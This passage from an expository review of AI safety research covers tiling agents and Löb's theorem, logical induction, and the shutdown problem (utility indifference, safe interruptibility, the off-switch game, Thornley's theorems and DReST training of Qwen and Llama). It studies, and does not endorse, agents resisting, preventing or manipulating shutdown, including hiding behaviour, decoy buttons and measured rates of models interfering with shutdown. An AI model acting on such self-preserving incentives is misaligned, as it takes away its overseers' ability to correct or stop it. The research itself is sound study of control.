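Suppose the goal is that the reactor does not overheat in the next κ steps. The successor acts only when it has proved that its action meets this goal, so the parent can conclude that the reactor will be safe for κ − 1 steps after the successor takes over. If the parent also proves that the first step is safe, it has covered all κ steps and can approve the successor. Löb's theorem does not block this reasoning, because T's guarantee that its own theorems are true depends on κ being above zero, which T cannot prove.

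This workaround fails for some kinds of goal. If the task is to press a button eventually, the parent can conclude only that, if κ > 0, someone will press it. That is weaker than what the successor proved, so trust still shrinks with each generation. Even in the reactor example, the agent never proves that the reactor will stay safe forever. People outside the system can see that the guarantee holds for every value of κ because they assume that T is sound, which the agent cannot prove.

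*Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) instead examined what should count as permission to act. If an agent may act on a statement A when it has proved either A or that A is provable, it might prove "either A is true or A is provable" without proving either half. It would then lack permission to act, even though proving either half would grant it. Letting proofs of provability count therefore does not remove the difficulty. The paper's solution adds to arithmetic a notion of assertibility, which is weaker than truth. Systems of this kind can prove that all their theorems are assertible, but they cannot in general conclude that an assertible statement is true.

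### Probabilities in place of proofs

In 2013 Paul Christiano, Yudkowsky, Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász tried replacing proof with probability. They showed that a system can assign probabilities to statements about its own probabilities and be right about them to any finite precision. If it gives φ a probability strictly between a and b, it is certain that it does so. If a sentence is true exactly when the system gives it a probability below one half, the system must give it exactly one half, and it remains unsure whether the value is slightly above or below. The system therefore lacks exact knowledge of its own probabilities, and the proof shows that such a system exists without giving a way to compute it. Fallenstein found in 2014 that the button problem returns in this setting.

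*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) described a computable method for assigning a probability to every sentence of a formal language and revising these probabilities daily while a slow theorem prover works in the background. Each probability is the market price of a share that pays $1 if the sentence is true, so a price of 50 cents means a probability of 50%. The traders are computer programs that look for mispriced shares. The prices form a logical inductor if no trader that runs in polynomial time (roughly, no reasonably fast program) can make unlimited profits while risking a limited amount. If shares in "the nth digit of π is a 7" kept selling for 20 cents as n grew, a trader could profit without limit by selling them. The price therefore approaches 10 cents, assuming no fast program can predict the digits.

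The market can also price sentences that refer to their own prices. In one example, each day has a sentence that is true exactly when its own price that day is below 80 cents. If the price were clearly below 80 cents, traders would buy because the share would be certain to pay out, and if it were clearly above, they would sell. Over time the prices converge on 80 cents, so closely that no fast program can tell which side they will fall on. A balanced price always exists because traders must adjust their orders smoothly as prices change and may not switch from buying to selling at a threshold.

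Garrabrant and colleagues also proved a form of self-trust, which they write roughly as

E_now(φ | P_later(φ) > p) ≳ p.

Here P_later(φ) is the probability the inductor will later give φ, and E_now is its present estimate. If asked how likely φ is, given that it will later rate φ above 95%, the inductor will answer at least about 95%, even if it now considers φ unlikely. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017), a shorter account of the work, notes that the theorem gives the inductor only limited-precision access to its later beliefs. If that access were exact, sentences like the one about 80 cents would make the theorem false.

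An inductor for Peano arithmetic also conforms to Gödel's theorem, and its probability for "Peano arithmetic is consistent" never approaches 1. But for any computable limit on proof length, however fast the limit grows from day to day, the inductor becomes nearly certain that no contradiction has a proof within it. Its confidence comes from experience, much as mathematicians' confidence in arithmetic does.

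Logical induction did not by itself solve the successor problem, because an agent must make a single decision, by a certain time, about whether to switch on a particular successor. Logical induction's guarantees concern the long run, over infinite sequences of similar questions, and nobody can compute how long the long run is. Someone could replace the first billion days of prices with nonsense and still have a logical inductor.

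A logical inductor forms beliefs but does not choose actions. An agent deciding whether to build a successor has to compare building it with not building it, and only one of these will happen. If the agent is a deterministic program, the option it doesn't take is logically impossible, and Garrabrant and colleagues had no guarantee that an inductor's beliefs about impossible cases are reasonable. Their theorem is also limited to an inductor's own later beliefs, while a successor may be a different kind of system with different information.

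*Formalizing the presumption of independence* later proposed another kind of reasoner, a heuristic estimator, which revises a numerical estimate as it receives new arguments. If such an estimator trusts itself, an argument showing that a good argument for X exists should already raise its estimate of X. Löb's theorem does not seem to forbid this, because the estimator can revise that estimate later. The paper claims only that this kind of self-trust is plausible.

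### Tiling after logical induction

*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) treats self-reference as one of many difficulties for an agent that is part of the world it reasons about. Work on tiling continued on a small scale. *Tiling Agents*, a list of posts on the discussion site LessWrong, includes a preliminary attempt at probabilistic tiling from August 2018 and posts by Abram Demski from 2024 and 2025. Demski left MIRI in August 2024 and announced a new search for tiling results that November in *Seeking Collaborators*.

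Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, credit Armstrong with observing in 2013 that Löb's theorem does not hold for probabilistic reasoning. They say that one agent trusts another if it would not prefer to modify that agent when given the chance, a definition that does not mention proof. Their agents follow updateless decision theory, which Wei Dai introduced in 2009. Such an agent takes the action it would have wanted to commit to before it learned what situation it was in.

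In one version of the theory, the agent chooses a complete policy in a single calculation. If its success depends only on its outward behaviour, then for every policy that includes self-modification, another policy produces the same behaviour without it and does equally well. The agent therefore never strictly prefers to modify itself, although it may be indifferent. Demski and colleagues do not find this theorem very satisfying. The agent settles everything at the start, so there is no later agent for it to trust, and nobody could build a powerful system that plans its response to every situation in advance.

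The other version chooses one action at a time and can fail to coordinate with itself. Demski and colleagues imagine an agent that twice chooses between a green and a red button, with its memory of the first choice erased. It earns $10 for choosing green both times, $5 for choosing red both times, and otherwise nothing. If the agent thinks its other choice is red with probability q, it expects 10(1 − q) dollars from green and 5q from red, so it chooses red whenever q is above two thirds. It would do better to rewrite itself as an agent that plans both choices together. To prove a tiling theorem, Demski and colleagues assume that this kind of coordination failure does not occur. They concede that the agent then trusts itself because of a "bold and unjustifiable assumption" that its own decisions are good. They also look for weaker assumptions about pairs of decisions, and describe all their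 results as sketches.

Bárász and colleagues showed in 2014 how Löb's theorem can produce cooperation between two programs, each of which cooperates if it can prove that the other will. Let P be the statement that both cooperate. If P is provable, each program finds the proof and cooperates, which makes P true. This argument can be formalized, so "if P is provable, then P" is provable, and by Löb's theorem P is provable. A version of the argument works for programs that can search only proofs of limited length.

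James Payor found a simpler relative of Löb's theorem, which Andrew Critch publicised in 2023. Write □P for "T proves P". Payor's lemma is that if T proves □(□P → P) → P, then T proves P. The argument is short:

1. P implies □P → P, as a matter of ordinary logic, so □P implies □(□P → P).
2. By the assumption, □(□P → P) implies P, so □P → P is a theorem.
3. T therefore proves □P → P, which means that □(□P → P) holds, and the assumption gives P.

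The proof needs no self-referential sentence, which makes it easier to adapt to probabilistic reasoning. It applies to a group of agents in which each cooperates once it proves "if it is provable that we all cooperate, then we all will". But these arguments work because the agents make the statement true by acting on a proof of it. Proving that a successor will keep a reactor cool does not cause it to do so, so cooperation theorems do not supply the missing second step in the parent's reasoning.

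Demski's project remains small. The *Understanding Trust project update* reports four mentees in spring 2025 and weekly meetings that have continued since. According to *Abram Demski*, his mentor page at the research training programme MATS, one aim is to model human scientific progress and AI progress as two logical inductors, and to ask when the first should trust the second. The 2016 theorem did not cover trust between two different reasoners.

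### Whether proof-based agents are a useful model

Today's AI systems choose their outputs with trained neural networks and do not search for proofs that an action is safe. Critics raised similar objections early. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) argued that logical certainty about the world is an illusion, because a proof about the environment rests on assumed probabilities, such as how reliable the agent's memory is, and so is no more trustworthy than a statistical calculation. In *Stable self-improvement as an AI safety problem*, published on Arbital, Christiano accepted that self-reference raises open philosophical questions but doubted that they matter much for safety, because a reasoner as capable as a human would probably treat a change to itself like any other decision under uncertainty.

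MIRI's researchers had never expected real agents to act only on proofs. In a paper presented in MIRI's *New report* (2015), Fallenstein and Nate Soares call this unlikely, but argue that proof-based agents were then the best available formal model of reasoning in general terms about a smarter successor. The *MIRI Technical Research Agenda* added that many of the same obstacles carry over to early probabilistic logics.

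Later work supports this reply in part. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that the obstacle affects standard logics of knowledge and belief, which underlie most models of agency in game theory, computer science and philosophy. In these logics, agents believe the consequences of their beliefs, know what they believe and believe every theorem of the logic. In one of them, it is also a theorem that agents never believe a contradiction. If the language allows sentences about the agent's own beliefs, Löb's theorem applies and the logic becomes inconsistent. The paper offers two weaker logics that avoid this.

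However, all of these models describe idealised reasoners. Logical inductors have imprecise knowledge of their own beliefs and never become certain that arithmetic is consistent, and they attain a useful kind of self-trust. This is strong evidence that Löb's theorem limits agents that demand proof, but much weaker evidence that it limits learned systems. The Vingean problem does not depend on the theorem, because people who train a more capable model, or let one model train another, still cannot check everything the new model will do.

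Formal proof may still have a more modest role in self-modification. Amin's *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection* proposes requiring self-modifying programs to supply a proof with each change, now that verification tools and language models have improved. If every version must submit its changes to the same fixed checker, a proof need only cover the next version's behavior and its inability to bypass the checker. No version has to prove the checker's logic sound, because the people who installed it have already accepted that. A commenter on *Seeking Collaborators* similarly preferred research that assumes a "fixed meta level" and lets the rest of the system become very powerful. The drawback of a fixed checker is that the system cannot use its own proofs to justify replacing it with a stronger one.

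## The first results on the shutdown problem, 2010 to 2018

An off switch is a cruder safeguard than a fixed proof checker, which limits how a system can modify itself. An agent with almost any goal has a reason to disable its off switch. For example, a robot whose only goal is to fetch coffee will fail if someone switches it off on the way, so it has a reason to resist even if it places no value on its own survival. The shutdown problem is to design a useful agent that shuts down when told to and doesn't try to prevent or cause that instruction.

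### Utility indifference

Armstrong (2010) made the first technical proposal in *Utility indifference*. Armstrong imagined a guard with a finger on a detonator, ready to blow up an AI at the first sign of betrayal. A very capable AI would take control of the detonator or the guard before misbehaving. Armstrong suggested changing the AI's utility function so that it would value an explosion as much as continuing to operate.

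Others had suggested making the AI believe that nobody would ever press the button. In *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents*, Armstrong (2015) objected that this belief is hard to define in basic terms and that false beliefs could have dangerous effects in a very intelligent system. Indifference instead changes the AI's values and leaves its beliefs accurate.

In Armstrong's scheme, the shutdown signal passes through a random event, such as a quantum measurement, which almost always lets it through. The scheme corrects the AI's utility so that, among futures with the same history up to that event, the average is the same whether or not the signal gets through. If the average is 100 when the event blocks the signal and 5 when the signal gets through, the correction adds 95 to every future in which it gets through. Armstrong proved that the AI's decisions before the event then do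 not depend on how likely the signal is to get through. The designers need to define only the random event, and they can apply the correction to a utility function too complicated for them to understand.

Armstrong also pointed out two weaknesses. An indifferent AI has no reason to protect the button, and may dismantle it for raw materials. An AI that rewrites itself might change its utility function in ways that defeat the purpose of the correction.

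### The five conditions and the reward for shutting down

Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, examined how far indifference could go. Armstrong was one of the four authors, and the other three worked at MIRI. They called an agent corrigible if it tolerates or assists its programmers' attempts to correct it or shut it down. They then listed five desiderata, or conditions, for the utility function of an agent with a shutdown button:

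1. The agent has an incentive to shut down if someone presses the button.
2. It has no incentive to prevent a press.
3. It has no incentive to press the button itself or to cause someone else to.
4. It has an incentive to build successors and subordinate agents only if they also obey shutdown commands.
5. Otherwise, it pursues its normal goal.

Their model has three steps. The agent acts, the programmers press the button or leave it alone, and the agent acts again after seeing which they did. If the programmers don't press the button, the agent receives its normal utility. If they do, it receives a reward c for shutting down and less for anything else. The difficulty is choosing c.

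Suppose the agent has three possible first actions. It can get on with its work, spend some effort on preventing a press, or spend the same effort on causing one:

| First action | Utility if nobody presses | Chance of a press | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 10 | 0.5 | 5 + 0.5c |
| Prevent a press | 9 | 0.1 | 8.1 + 0.1c |
| Cause a press | 9 | 0.9 | 0.9 + 0.9c |

The agent prefers preventing a press to the default if c is below 7.75, and prefers causing one if c is above 10.25. The first two theorems in *Corrigibility* generalise this to any action that changes the probability of a press, however much utility the action sacrifices. The agent prefers an action that makes a press less likely to the default if c is low enough, and one that makes a press more likely if c is high enough. The second failure can also be harmful, because an agent that cannot reach its own button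 might deliberately do damage to get the programmers to press it.

*A Pedagogical Guide to Corrigibility* points out that these theorems follow from ordinary reasoning about expected value, not from anything special about shutdown. A gambler who can win $100 or $10 will also accept a somewhat smaller prize for a better chance of the larger one.

The two theorems do not conflict, because there can be a safe range between the thresholds. Soares and colleagues set c equal to the most the agent could earn if nobody pressed the button, 10 in this example. The default is then worth 10, preventing a press is worth 9.1, and causing one is worth 9.9, so the agent has no incentive to interfere. The safe range narrows as the penalty for interfering shrinks. If the penalty were 0.1 instead of 1, c would have to lie between 9.775 and 10.025.

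A fixed reward also goes out of date. An agent that wins the lottery can suddenly achieve much more by carrying on, which gives it a reason to resist shutdown, and one that suffers a loss may prefer to be off. Soares and colleagues therefore used a version of Armstrong's correction that depends on the agent's first action *a*. If someone presses the button, the agent receives its shutdown utility plus

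f(a) = E(normal utility | no press, a) − E(shutdown utility | press, a).

The first term compensates the agent for what it loses by shutting down, and the second cancels whatever it expected to gain. The expected utility of any first action then equals its expected normal utility if nobody presses the button. Soares and colleagues proved that this agent shuts down after a press and will not give up any utility, however little, to change the probability of a press. Until the button is pressed, the agent acts exactly like one that has only the normal goal and is certain that nobody will press the button.

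### What indifference fails to provide

Indifference fails the fourth condition because an agent that plans as though nobody will ever press the button has no reason to prepare for a press. Suppose the agent is writing software to control heavy machinery on a building site. A version that ignores shutdown commands scores 10 on the agent's normal goal, while one that brings the machines safely to a halt takes slightly longer to write and scores 9.99. On the shutdown utility, the first version might score −1,000 and the second 0. The agent still chooses the first, because the correction makes up the whole difference if someone presses the button.

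*A Pedagogical Guide to Corrigibility* compares this to a casino game. A player divides $100 between a red box and a blue box, and a coin toss decides which one the player gets. Before the toss, the attendant tops up the blue box to match the red one. The player should put all the money in the red box, since the attendant will then put $100 in the blue one. An AI that coordinates drones would likewise devote no resources to making sure the drones could land safely after a shutdown.

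The other failure is an incentive to "manage the news". Suppose the agent's normal utility is 10 if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails, so that watching the toss has an expected utility of 5. The agent could instead build a small arm that presses the shutdown button whenever the coin lands tails. An unpressed button would then always mean heads, so the agent values building the arm at 10, although the arm has no effect on the coin. By the same reasoning, the agent would remove a device that pressed the button on heads. It therefore has incentives both to cause and to prevent presses, which violates the second and third conditions, even though it would give up no utility merely to change the probability of a press.

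Soares and colleagues thought this second failure might be fixable, perhaps with an agent that predicts what would happen if nobody pressed the button, instead of treating an unpressed button as evidence. They found the first failure harder to fix because the fourth and fifth conditions can conflict. If "otherwise pursue the normal goal" means behaving exactly as an agent with only that goal would, the agent can never sacrifice any of that goal to keep its successors under control. A weaker reading would allow some sacrifice, but someone must then decide how much. Allowing unlimited sacrifice would also be wrong, because the agent might use valuable resources to check repeatedly that it could still shut down.

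*Corrigibility* (2015) gives counterexamples to particular utility functions and reports that its authors knew of no function that met all five conditions. They thought it possible, but did not prove, that no simple combination of a normal and a shutdown utility would work, so the paper is not an impossibility proof, though it is easy to misremember as one. They also suggested that a solution might have to abandon utility maximisation. The philosopher Elliott Thornley later proved theorems about the problem, and researchers still dispute what the 2015 failure to find a suitable function shows.

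Several people tried to repair indifference. Arbital's *Utility indifference* describes one attempt, which gives the normal goal a fixed weight of 75% and the shutdown goal 25%, whatever the real chance of a press. This brings back the coin problem on a larger scale. If an asteroid is about to hit the Earth, the agent can commit to pressing the button only if the asteroid strikes, and will then act as if the chance of a strike were 25%. Chris Olah and Jessica Taylor considered using the true probability of a press instead, and looking for an action that is still best given the probability it produces. In the asteroid case there may be no such action, since each plan changes the probability in a way that makes a different plan look better.

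Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards*, applied indifference to a wider range of problems. In their example, a robot gives wristbands to adults at the door of a concert and later sells drinks to people wearing them. It loses reward for asking for identification and for mistakes that a human inspector catches, but inspectors check only 1% of visitors. Its expected reward per visitor is about 0.50 if it gives wristbands to people who look like adults, and 0.99 if it gives them to everyone. The incentive to give everyone a wristband disappears if the reward for a drink depends on whether the customer would have had a wristband under a policy of checking everyone's identification, because the robot cannot influence whether that is true.

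A hypothetical check of this kind gives people no control over the actual robot, so Armstrong and O'Rourke offered other methods for controlling it. To switch an agent from one goal to another, they again used compensating rewards. They noted that this approach was not stable, since an agent would neither gain nor lose by deleting the compensation. They hoped that later research would move past indifference and produce agents that actively help people correct them.

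### Safe interruptibility

*Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) studied a narrower question about reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from rewards by trial and error. In its example, a warehouse robot gets a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying a box in from outside. It rains half the time, and when it does, an operator shuts the robot down and brings it inside. The robot may learn from this to stay indoors, although the operator only wanted to keep it dry. An agent is safely interruptible if such interventions do not bias what it eventually learns, so that it ends up acting as if nobody would interrupt it again.

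Orseau and Armstrong proved that whether an agent learns to avoid interruptions depends on its learning algorithm. In one of their examples, an agent can earn 0.9 per step by staying where it is, or 1 per step by taking a route where its operators often interrupt it at one point. Each step of delay halves the value of a reward, so staying is worth 1.8. The route is worth 2 without interruptions, but less than 1.75 if they happen at least half the time. The Sarsa algorithm learns the value of what the agent actually does, interruptions included, so it learns to stay. Q-learning values each situation by the best action available there, whether or not the agent got to take it, so it learns to take the route. Sarsa becomes safely interruptible if it updates its estimates using the action it would have chosen without the interruption.

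The proofs for these two algorithms assume a finite number of situations, each reachable from every other. The agent must also keep exploring, so it ignores some presses of the button early in training, and the chance that it obeys rises towards certainty only gradually. Orseau and Armstrong extended the result to an idealised agent that can learn to act well in any deterministic environment a computer could simulate, although no computer could run the agent itself. They also assumed that the designers had specified the reward correctly, whereas *Corrigibility* assumed that the programmers' first attempt at a goal might be wrong.

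Some news reports treated this work as a general solution to the off-switch problem. As far as Arbital could tell, neither author had claimed that. Q-learning is interruptible because its updates are calculated as if the agent will always take the best action in future, so it cannot represent the possibility of an interruption. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) calls this approach "ignorance". The theorems do not cover an agent that understands what the button does and can plan around it or change its own code.

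### The off-switch game and Carey's reply

Christiano objected in a comment on the Arbital page that indifference treats a symptom. He had understood the original motivation to be that an AI with some intellectual humility would accept correction, and indifference does not provide that humility. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues modelled something close to this humility in *The Off-Switch Game* (2016). Their robot wants whatever the human wants but is unsure what that is, so it treats a press of the off switch as information.

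The robot has a plan and can bypass the switch and act at once, switch itself off, or announce the plan and let the human decide. Suppose it thinks the plan is worth 10 to the human with probability 0.8 and −20 with probability 0.2. Acting at once has an expected value of 8 − 4 = 4, and switching off is worth 0. A rational human who knows the plan's true value will allow it if it is good and stop it if it is bad, so letting the human decide has an expected value of 8. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that with a rational human, letting the human decide is never worse than the other options, and is strictly better whenever the robot gives some probability to the plan being good and some to its being bad.

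This depends on the human's choice being informative. If lightning stopped the plan half the time, whatever its value, waiting would be worth only 2. Human error also makes waiting less valuable. If the human makes the wrong choice with probability q, waiting is worth 8 − 12q, so the robot should bypass the switch once q exceeds one third. A robot that is certain its plan is good will defer only to a human who never makes a mistake. Refusing to defer is sometimes right. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car, which should not offer an off switch to a toddler it is taking to nursery school. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025), a later version of the model, likewise finds that when the human is not fully rational, the robot will leave the switch alone only if it is uncertain.

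Making the robot as uncertain as possible does not solve this problem. In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, a robot that was less confident than its evidence warranted deferred more readily but produced less value, and the loss grew with the number of actions it could choose from. They also acknowledged that the human's decision is the robot's only source of information in the game. If the robot could learn about the plan in another way, it might disable the switch, find out more and then decide for itself.

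Soares and colleagues had already doubted that uncertainty about goals would be enough to make an agent accept correction. They described an agent whose programmers tell it to maximise people's inner satisfaction because they believe they can correct it by expressing dissatisfaction. The agent's uncertainty covers only the possibilities that its programmers thought to include. It might be unsure whether opiates or stimulants satisfy people more, and try to find out, but it would still resist anyone who tried to stop it from drugging people.

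*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) gives a worked example of this objection. CIRL, cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the general framework behind the off-switch game. A robot can take a safe action worth 1 or a risky one worth either 2 or −50, with equal probability, depending on preferences that only the human knows. In 10% of cases, a programmer has made a sign error, and the robot scores the −50 as +54. A faulty robot then prefers the risky action whatever it learns about the human, because both 2 and 54 are more than 1. In 5% of cases, the robot is faulty and the true value is −50, which lowers the human's average payoff by 2.5. The other cases add at most 1.9 to the average, so the human loses overall whatever instructions they give. A shutdown command doesn't help, since the faulty robot has no incentive to follow it.

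If the designers hard-code obedience to that command, the human can order the safe action and shut down any robot that does something else, for an average gain of 0.9. But a faulty robot will avoid the place where the command works if it can find a way around. Giving the robot a large reward for shutting down makes correctly built robots shut down too. In Carey's version of utility indifference, the robot's behavior depends on whether the detour slightly lowers its utility or slightly raises it, for example because the robot can use the switch's parts for something else.

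The theorem in *The Off-Switch Game* still holds, because it assumes that the robot draws correct conclusions about the human's preferences from the evidence, and Carey's faulty robot does not. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had planned to study errors in the robot's model. But Carey's objection is serious, because the guarantee may fail when the designers have made a mistake, which is when people most need an off switch. *Human Control* (2023) later listed conditions under which an agent of this kind does obey, including that the human never asks for an unnecessary shutdown and that the agent knows what the human has observed.

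Smitha Milli and colleagues proposed that a robot check for its own errors by first following orders for a while, then continuing to defer to the human if its model predicted those orders badly. Carey replied that an error may also keep the test from detecting it. For example, a robot that cannot tell two actions apart, and always performs the worse one, will predict the human's orders perfectly and then do the wrong thing indefinitely.

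Carey instead proposed a shutdown module small enough to verify rigorously, as the seL4 developers did with their kernel. The module would work even if the rest of the system contained serious mistakes. It would have to be able to override the robot's actions, and the robot would need a small incentive to keep it and no incentive to remove it. Carey thought such a system could feasibly be described in the CIRL framework but did not supply a design. The incentive to keep the module is close to the one that indifference had failed to provide in 2015.

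## Work on the shutdown problem after the first results, 2019 to 2026

The 2015 theorems applied to agents that maximise expected utility, and showed only that such agents often have an incentive to interfere with their shutdown button. Thornley (2024), in *The shutdown problem*, proved three theorems that cover a wider class of agents and specify when those agents will act on that incentive. This stronger negative result also gave researchers a list of conditions to examine, and Thornley has since built a research programme on dropping one of them.

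### Thornley's theorems

In the basic model, an agent can leave its shutdown button alone, try to prevent a press, or try to cause one. Its choice changes the probability of a press and nothing else. Thornley proved that an agent will reliably try to prevent a press if it prefers what happens when nobody presses the button, and will reliably try to cause one if it prefers what happens when somebody does. The theorem has six conditions:

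- the agent's preference between two options does not depend on which other options are available;
- it predicts what it would do at the next step and judges its present actions accordingly;
- it does not care, for its own sake, whether it has tried to manipulate the button;
- it does not care about shifts of probability between outcomes when it is indifferent between them;
- its preferences are transitive, so that if it likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, it likes X at least as much as Z;
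- it prefers X to Y exactly when it prefers a higher chance of getting X instead of Y to a lower one.

The result depends mostly on the last condition. Trying to prevent the shutdown button from being pressed makes an agent more likely to keep running, so an agent that prefers to keep running also prefers to try.

This theorem would not apply to an agent with no preference about the button, but Thornley's next result suggests that useful agents will rarely lack such preferences. He assumes that the agent's preferences are transitive, don't depend on which other options are available, and are complete, meaning that for any two options the agent either prefers one or is exactly indifferent. If it is exactly indifferent, the slightest improvement to either option produces a preference. Suppose an agent is meant to discover facts and prefers more facts to fewer whenever the time of shutdown is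 the same. It might discover anything from 0 to 5 facts in a short run or in a long one, which gives 36 ways to pair a short run with a long one. Because it prefers more facts, it can be indifferent between each short run and at most one long run, so it has a preference in at least 30 of the 36 pairs.

The third theorem concerns patient agents, which are willing to accept less now for more later. Thornley proved that a patient agent with complete preferences will sometimes make such sacrifices to prevent or cause a press of the button, and that more patient agents will sacrifice more. The time or resources that interfering with a button usually takes will therefore not always deter the agent. Suppose an agent would rather find 101 facts tomorrow than 50 today, and does not mind whether it shuts down tonight or after an idle day tomorrow. It then prefers finding nothing today and 101 facts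 tomorrow to finding 50 today and shutting down tonight, so it would give up all of today's work to stay switched on. The proof again assumes transitivity and independence from other options, and also that the agent is indifferent between two histories if they have the same utility at every step and the same time of shutdown.

To be sure that an agent will leave its shutdown button alone, designers must be sure that it violates at least one of the conditions. Thornley proposed asking of each condition whether a useful agent could be trained to violate it, and whether the violation would help keep the agent under control. Most of the conditions do badly on one question or the other. An agent that never thought a single step ahead would be little use, and one that did not care about better chances could hardly act sensibly. Armstrong's indifference scheme violates independence from other options,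 but it has the faults that Soares and colleagues described. Impatient agents would give up less to interfere with the button, but would also be less useful.

The most natural idea is to train the agent to dislike manipulating the button. Trainers could penalise it for blocking someone from reaching the button, but it could also hide its bad behaviour, make misleading arguments or threats, or build a decoy button. Even if they trained against every method they could think of, they could not tell whether the agent had learned a general aversion or only a list of forbidden methods. Nor would they know whether the aversion would survive an unusually good opportunity to manipulate the button. Thornley found no condition for which both answers were a clear yes, and went on to explore dropping completeness.

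### Agents with incomplete preferences

An agent has a preferential gap between two options if it prefers neither, and would still prefer neither after some improvement to one of them. Preferences that contain such a gap are incomplete. *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (Thornley, 2025) gives the example of a person who chooses at random between pistachio and mint ice cream, and also between pistachio and mint with chocolate chips, but always chooses mint with chips over plain mint. Utilities cannot represent this pattern, because pistachio would need the same utility as both kinds of mint, while mint with chips would need a higher utility than plain mint.

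Thornley proposes training agents to have preferences only between trajectories of the same length (POST), where a trajectory is a possible life of the agent from start to shutdown. A POST agent that cares about paperclips would prefer a life with five paperclips to an equally long life with four, but no number of paperclips would make it prefer a life of one length to a life of another. Thornley defines preference by behaviour, so the agent prefers X to Y if it always chooses X, and lacks a preference if it chooses between them at random.

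Thornley answers the objection that an agent like this might resist shutdown at random. In practice, Thornley argues, a competent agent never chooses a length of life outright, because whatever it does leaves some chance of shutdown at each time. It chooses between sets of probabilities. Thornley adds the condition that an agent with no preference between several outcomes will not give anything up to make some of them more likely. For example, someone who has no preference among the flavours on a prize wheel will not bribe the ice-cream seller to bias the spin. Thornley calls an agent neutral if it never gives anything up to shift probability between different lengths of life.

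In Thornley's example, an agent that cares only about paperclips can allow its shutdown or spend one paperclip's worth of effort resisting:

| | Paperclips if it shuts down early | Paperclips if it shuts down late | Expected paperclips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow | 1 (probability 0.9) | 3 (probability 0.1) | 1.2 |
| Resist | 0 (probability 0.1) | 2 (probability 0.9) | 1.8 |

An agent that maximised the expected number of paperclips would resist shutdown. A neutral agent compares resisting with allowing shutdown separately for each of the two possible shutdown times, finds that allowing it is better in both cases, and allows it. The agent does not need good values to behave this way, so Thornley offers the method as a safeguard in case other training goes wrong.

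The argument requires that resisting shutdown leave the agent worse off. Thornley thinks it nearly always will, because resisting takes effort away from the goal, but there are exceptions. The agent might build its factory on top of the shutdown button because that is the best site. It might also treat surviving after resistance as evidence of its own power, and so expect to make many more paperclips if it resists and survives. In such cases resistance would not be worse for every time of shutdown, so neutrality would not rule it out.

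With some further assumptions, Thornley proves that a neutral agent maximises expected utility as if it could not affect its chance of shutdown at any moment. Such an agent can still invest, for example by choosing an action that earns three dollars later over one that earns a dollar now. Designers can make it act as if shutdown had any fixed probability they choose. Armstrong's indifferent agent instead acts as if nobody will ever press the shutdown button, so it would start a long project even when shutdown was almost certain to come first.

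### Training agents to be neutral

Standard reinforcement learning usually gives an agent no reason to choose at random. Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024), in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, tested a reward function that does, called DReST, for Discounted Reward for Same-Length Trajectories. An agent moves around a small grid collecting coins, and can press a button that delays its shutdown. It goes through the same grid many times and cannot remember its earlier runs. On run *i*, a coin of value *c* earns a reward of

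λ^(n − (i − 1)/k) × c/m.

Here λ is a number between 0 and 1, *n* is the number of earlier runs in which the agent chose the same length as in the current run, *k* is the number of possible lengths, and *m* is the most the agent could collect in a run of that length. Suppose λ is 0.9, there are two lengths, and the agent chose the long one in its first two runs. If it collects everything available in the third run, it earns 0.9 for choosing the long run again and about 1.11 for choosing the short one. An agent with a memory could alternate between the lengths, but an agent without one does best by choosing each length half the time and collecting as much as that length allows.

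Simple agents learned to do this in the 2024 experiments. Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, moved on to neural networks and tested them in situations they had not met in training. They scored neutrality by the randomness of the agent's choice of length, with 0 for an agent that always chooses the same length and 1 for an agent that chooses equally between two. Usefulness is the share of the available coins that the agent collects, given the length it chose. The version of *Towards Shutdownable Agents* posted on LessWrong gives these averages for new grids, under two standard training algorithms, PPO and A2C:

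| | Neutrality | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward, PPO | 0.000 | 0.667 |
| Ordinary reward, A2C | 0.000 | 0.635 |
| DReST, PPO | 0.747 | 0.742 |
| DReST, A2C | 0.769 | 0.742 |

The researchers had not expected the gain in usefulness. The agents with ordinary rewards did better on the training grids, so the random choices may have kept the DReST agents from overfitting to those grids.

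The team also fine-tuned two small language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, on 2,048 multiple-choice prompts. A typical prompt sets a task, such as writing a policy memo, and offers a better or worse result, either at the default shutdown time or after extra running time. On new kinds of task, the average probability that Qwen chose the longer run fell from 0.995 to 0.487, and Llama's fell from 0.789 to 0.502. Both almost always chose the better result for the length they picked.

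A test closer to the real problem measured whether the models would give up some of their score to influence their shutdown, which the training prompts had not covered. In one of its 500 prompts, a model is drafting a speech. It has a 60% chance of an early shutdown, with a draft that scores 4, and a 40% chance of a later one, with a draft that scores 9. It can cut the chance of early shutdown to 30%, but the draft then scores one point lower in either case. Interfering raises the expected score from 6.0 to 6.5, but a neutral agent would never do it. Training cut Qwen's average probability of interfering from 0.62 to 0.30, and Llama's from 0.42 to 0.23. Before training, interfering was the most likely answer on more than half of the prompts for both models. Afterwards, it was the most likely answer on about 1% of prompts for Qwen and none for Llama.

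These models are still some way from neutral. A neutral agent would never give anything up to delay its shutdown, but a model that assigns this option a probability of 0.3 would choose it in about 30% of sampled answers. Llama also became reluctant to influence shutdown even when doing so would have improved its score whatever happened, so it may have learned a cruder rule, such as never influencing shutdown. The tests so far have all been multiple choice, and the team plans to test language-model agents that work on computers.

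### Objections to neutral agents

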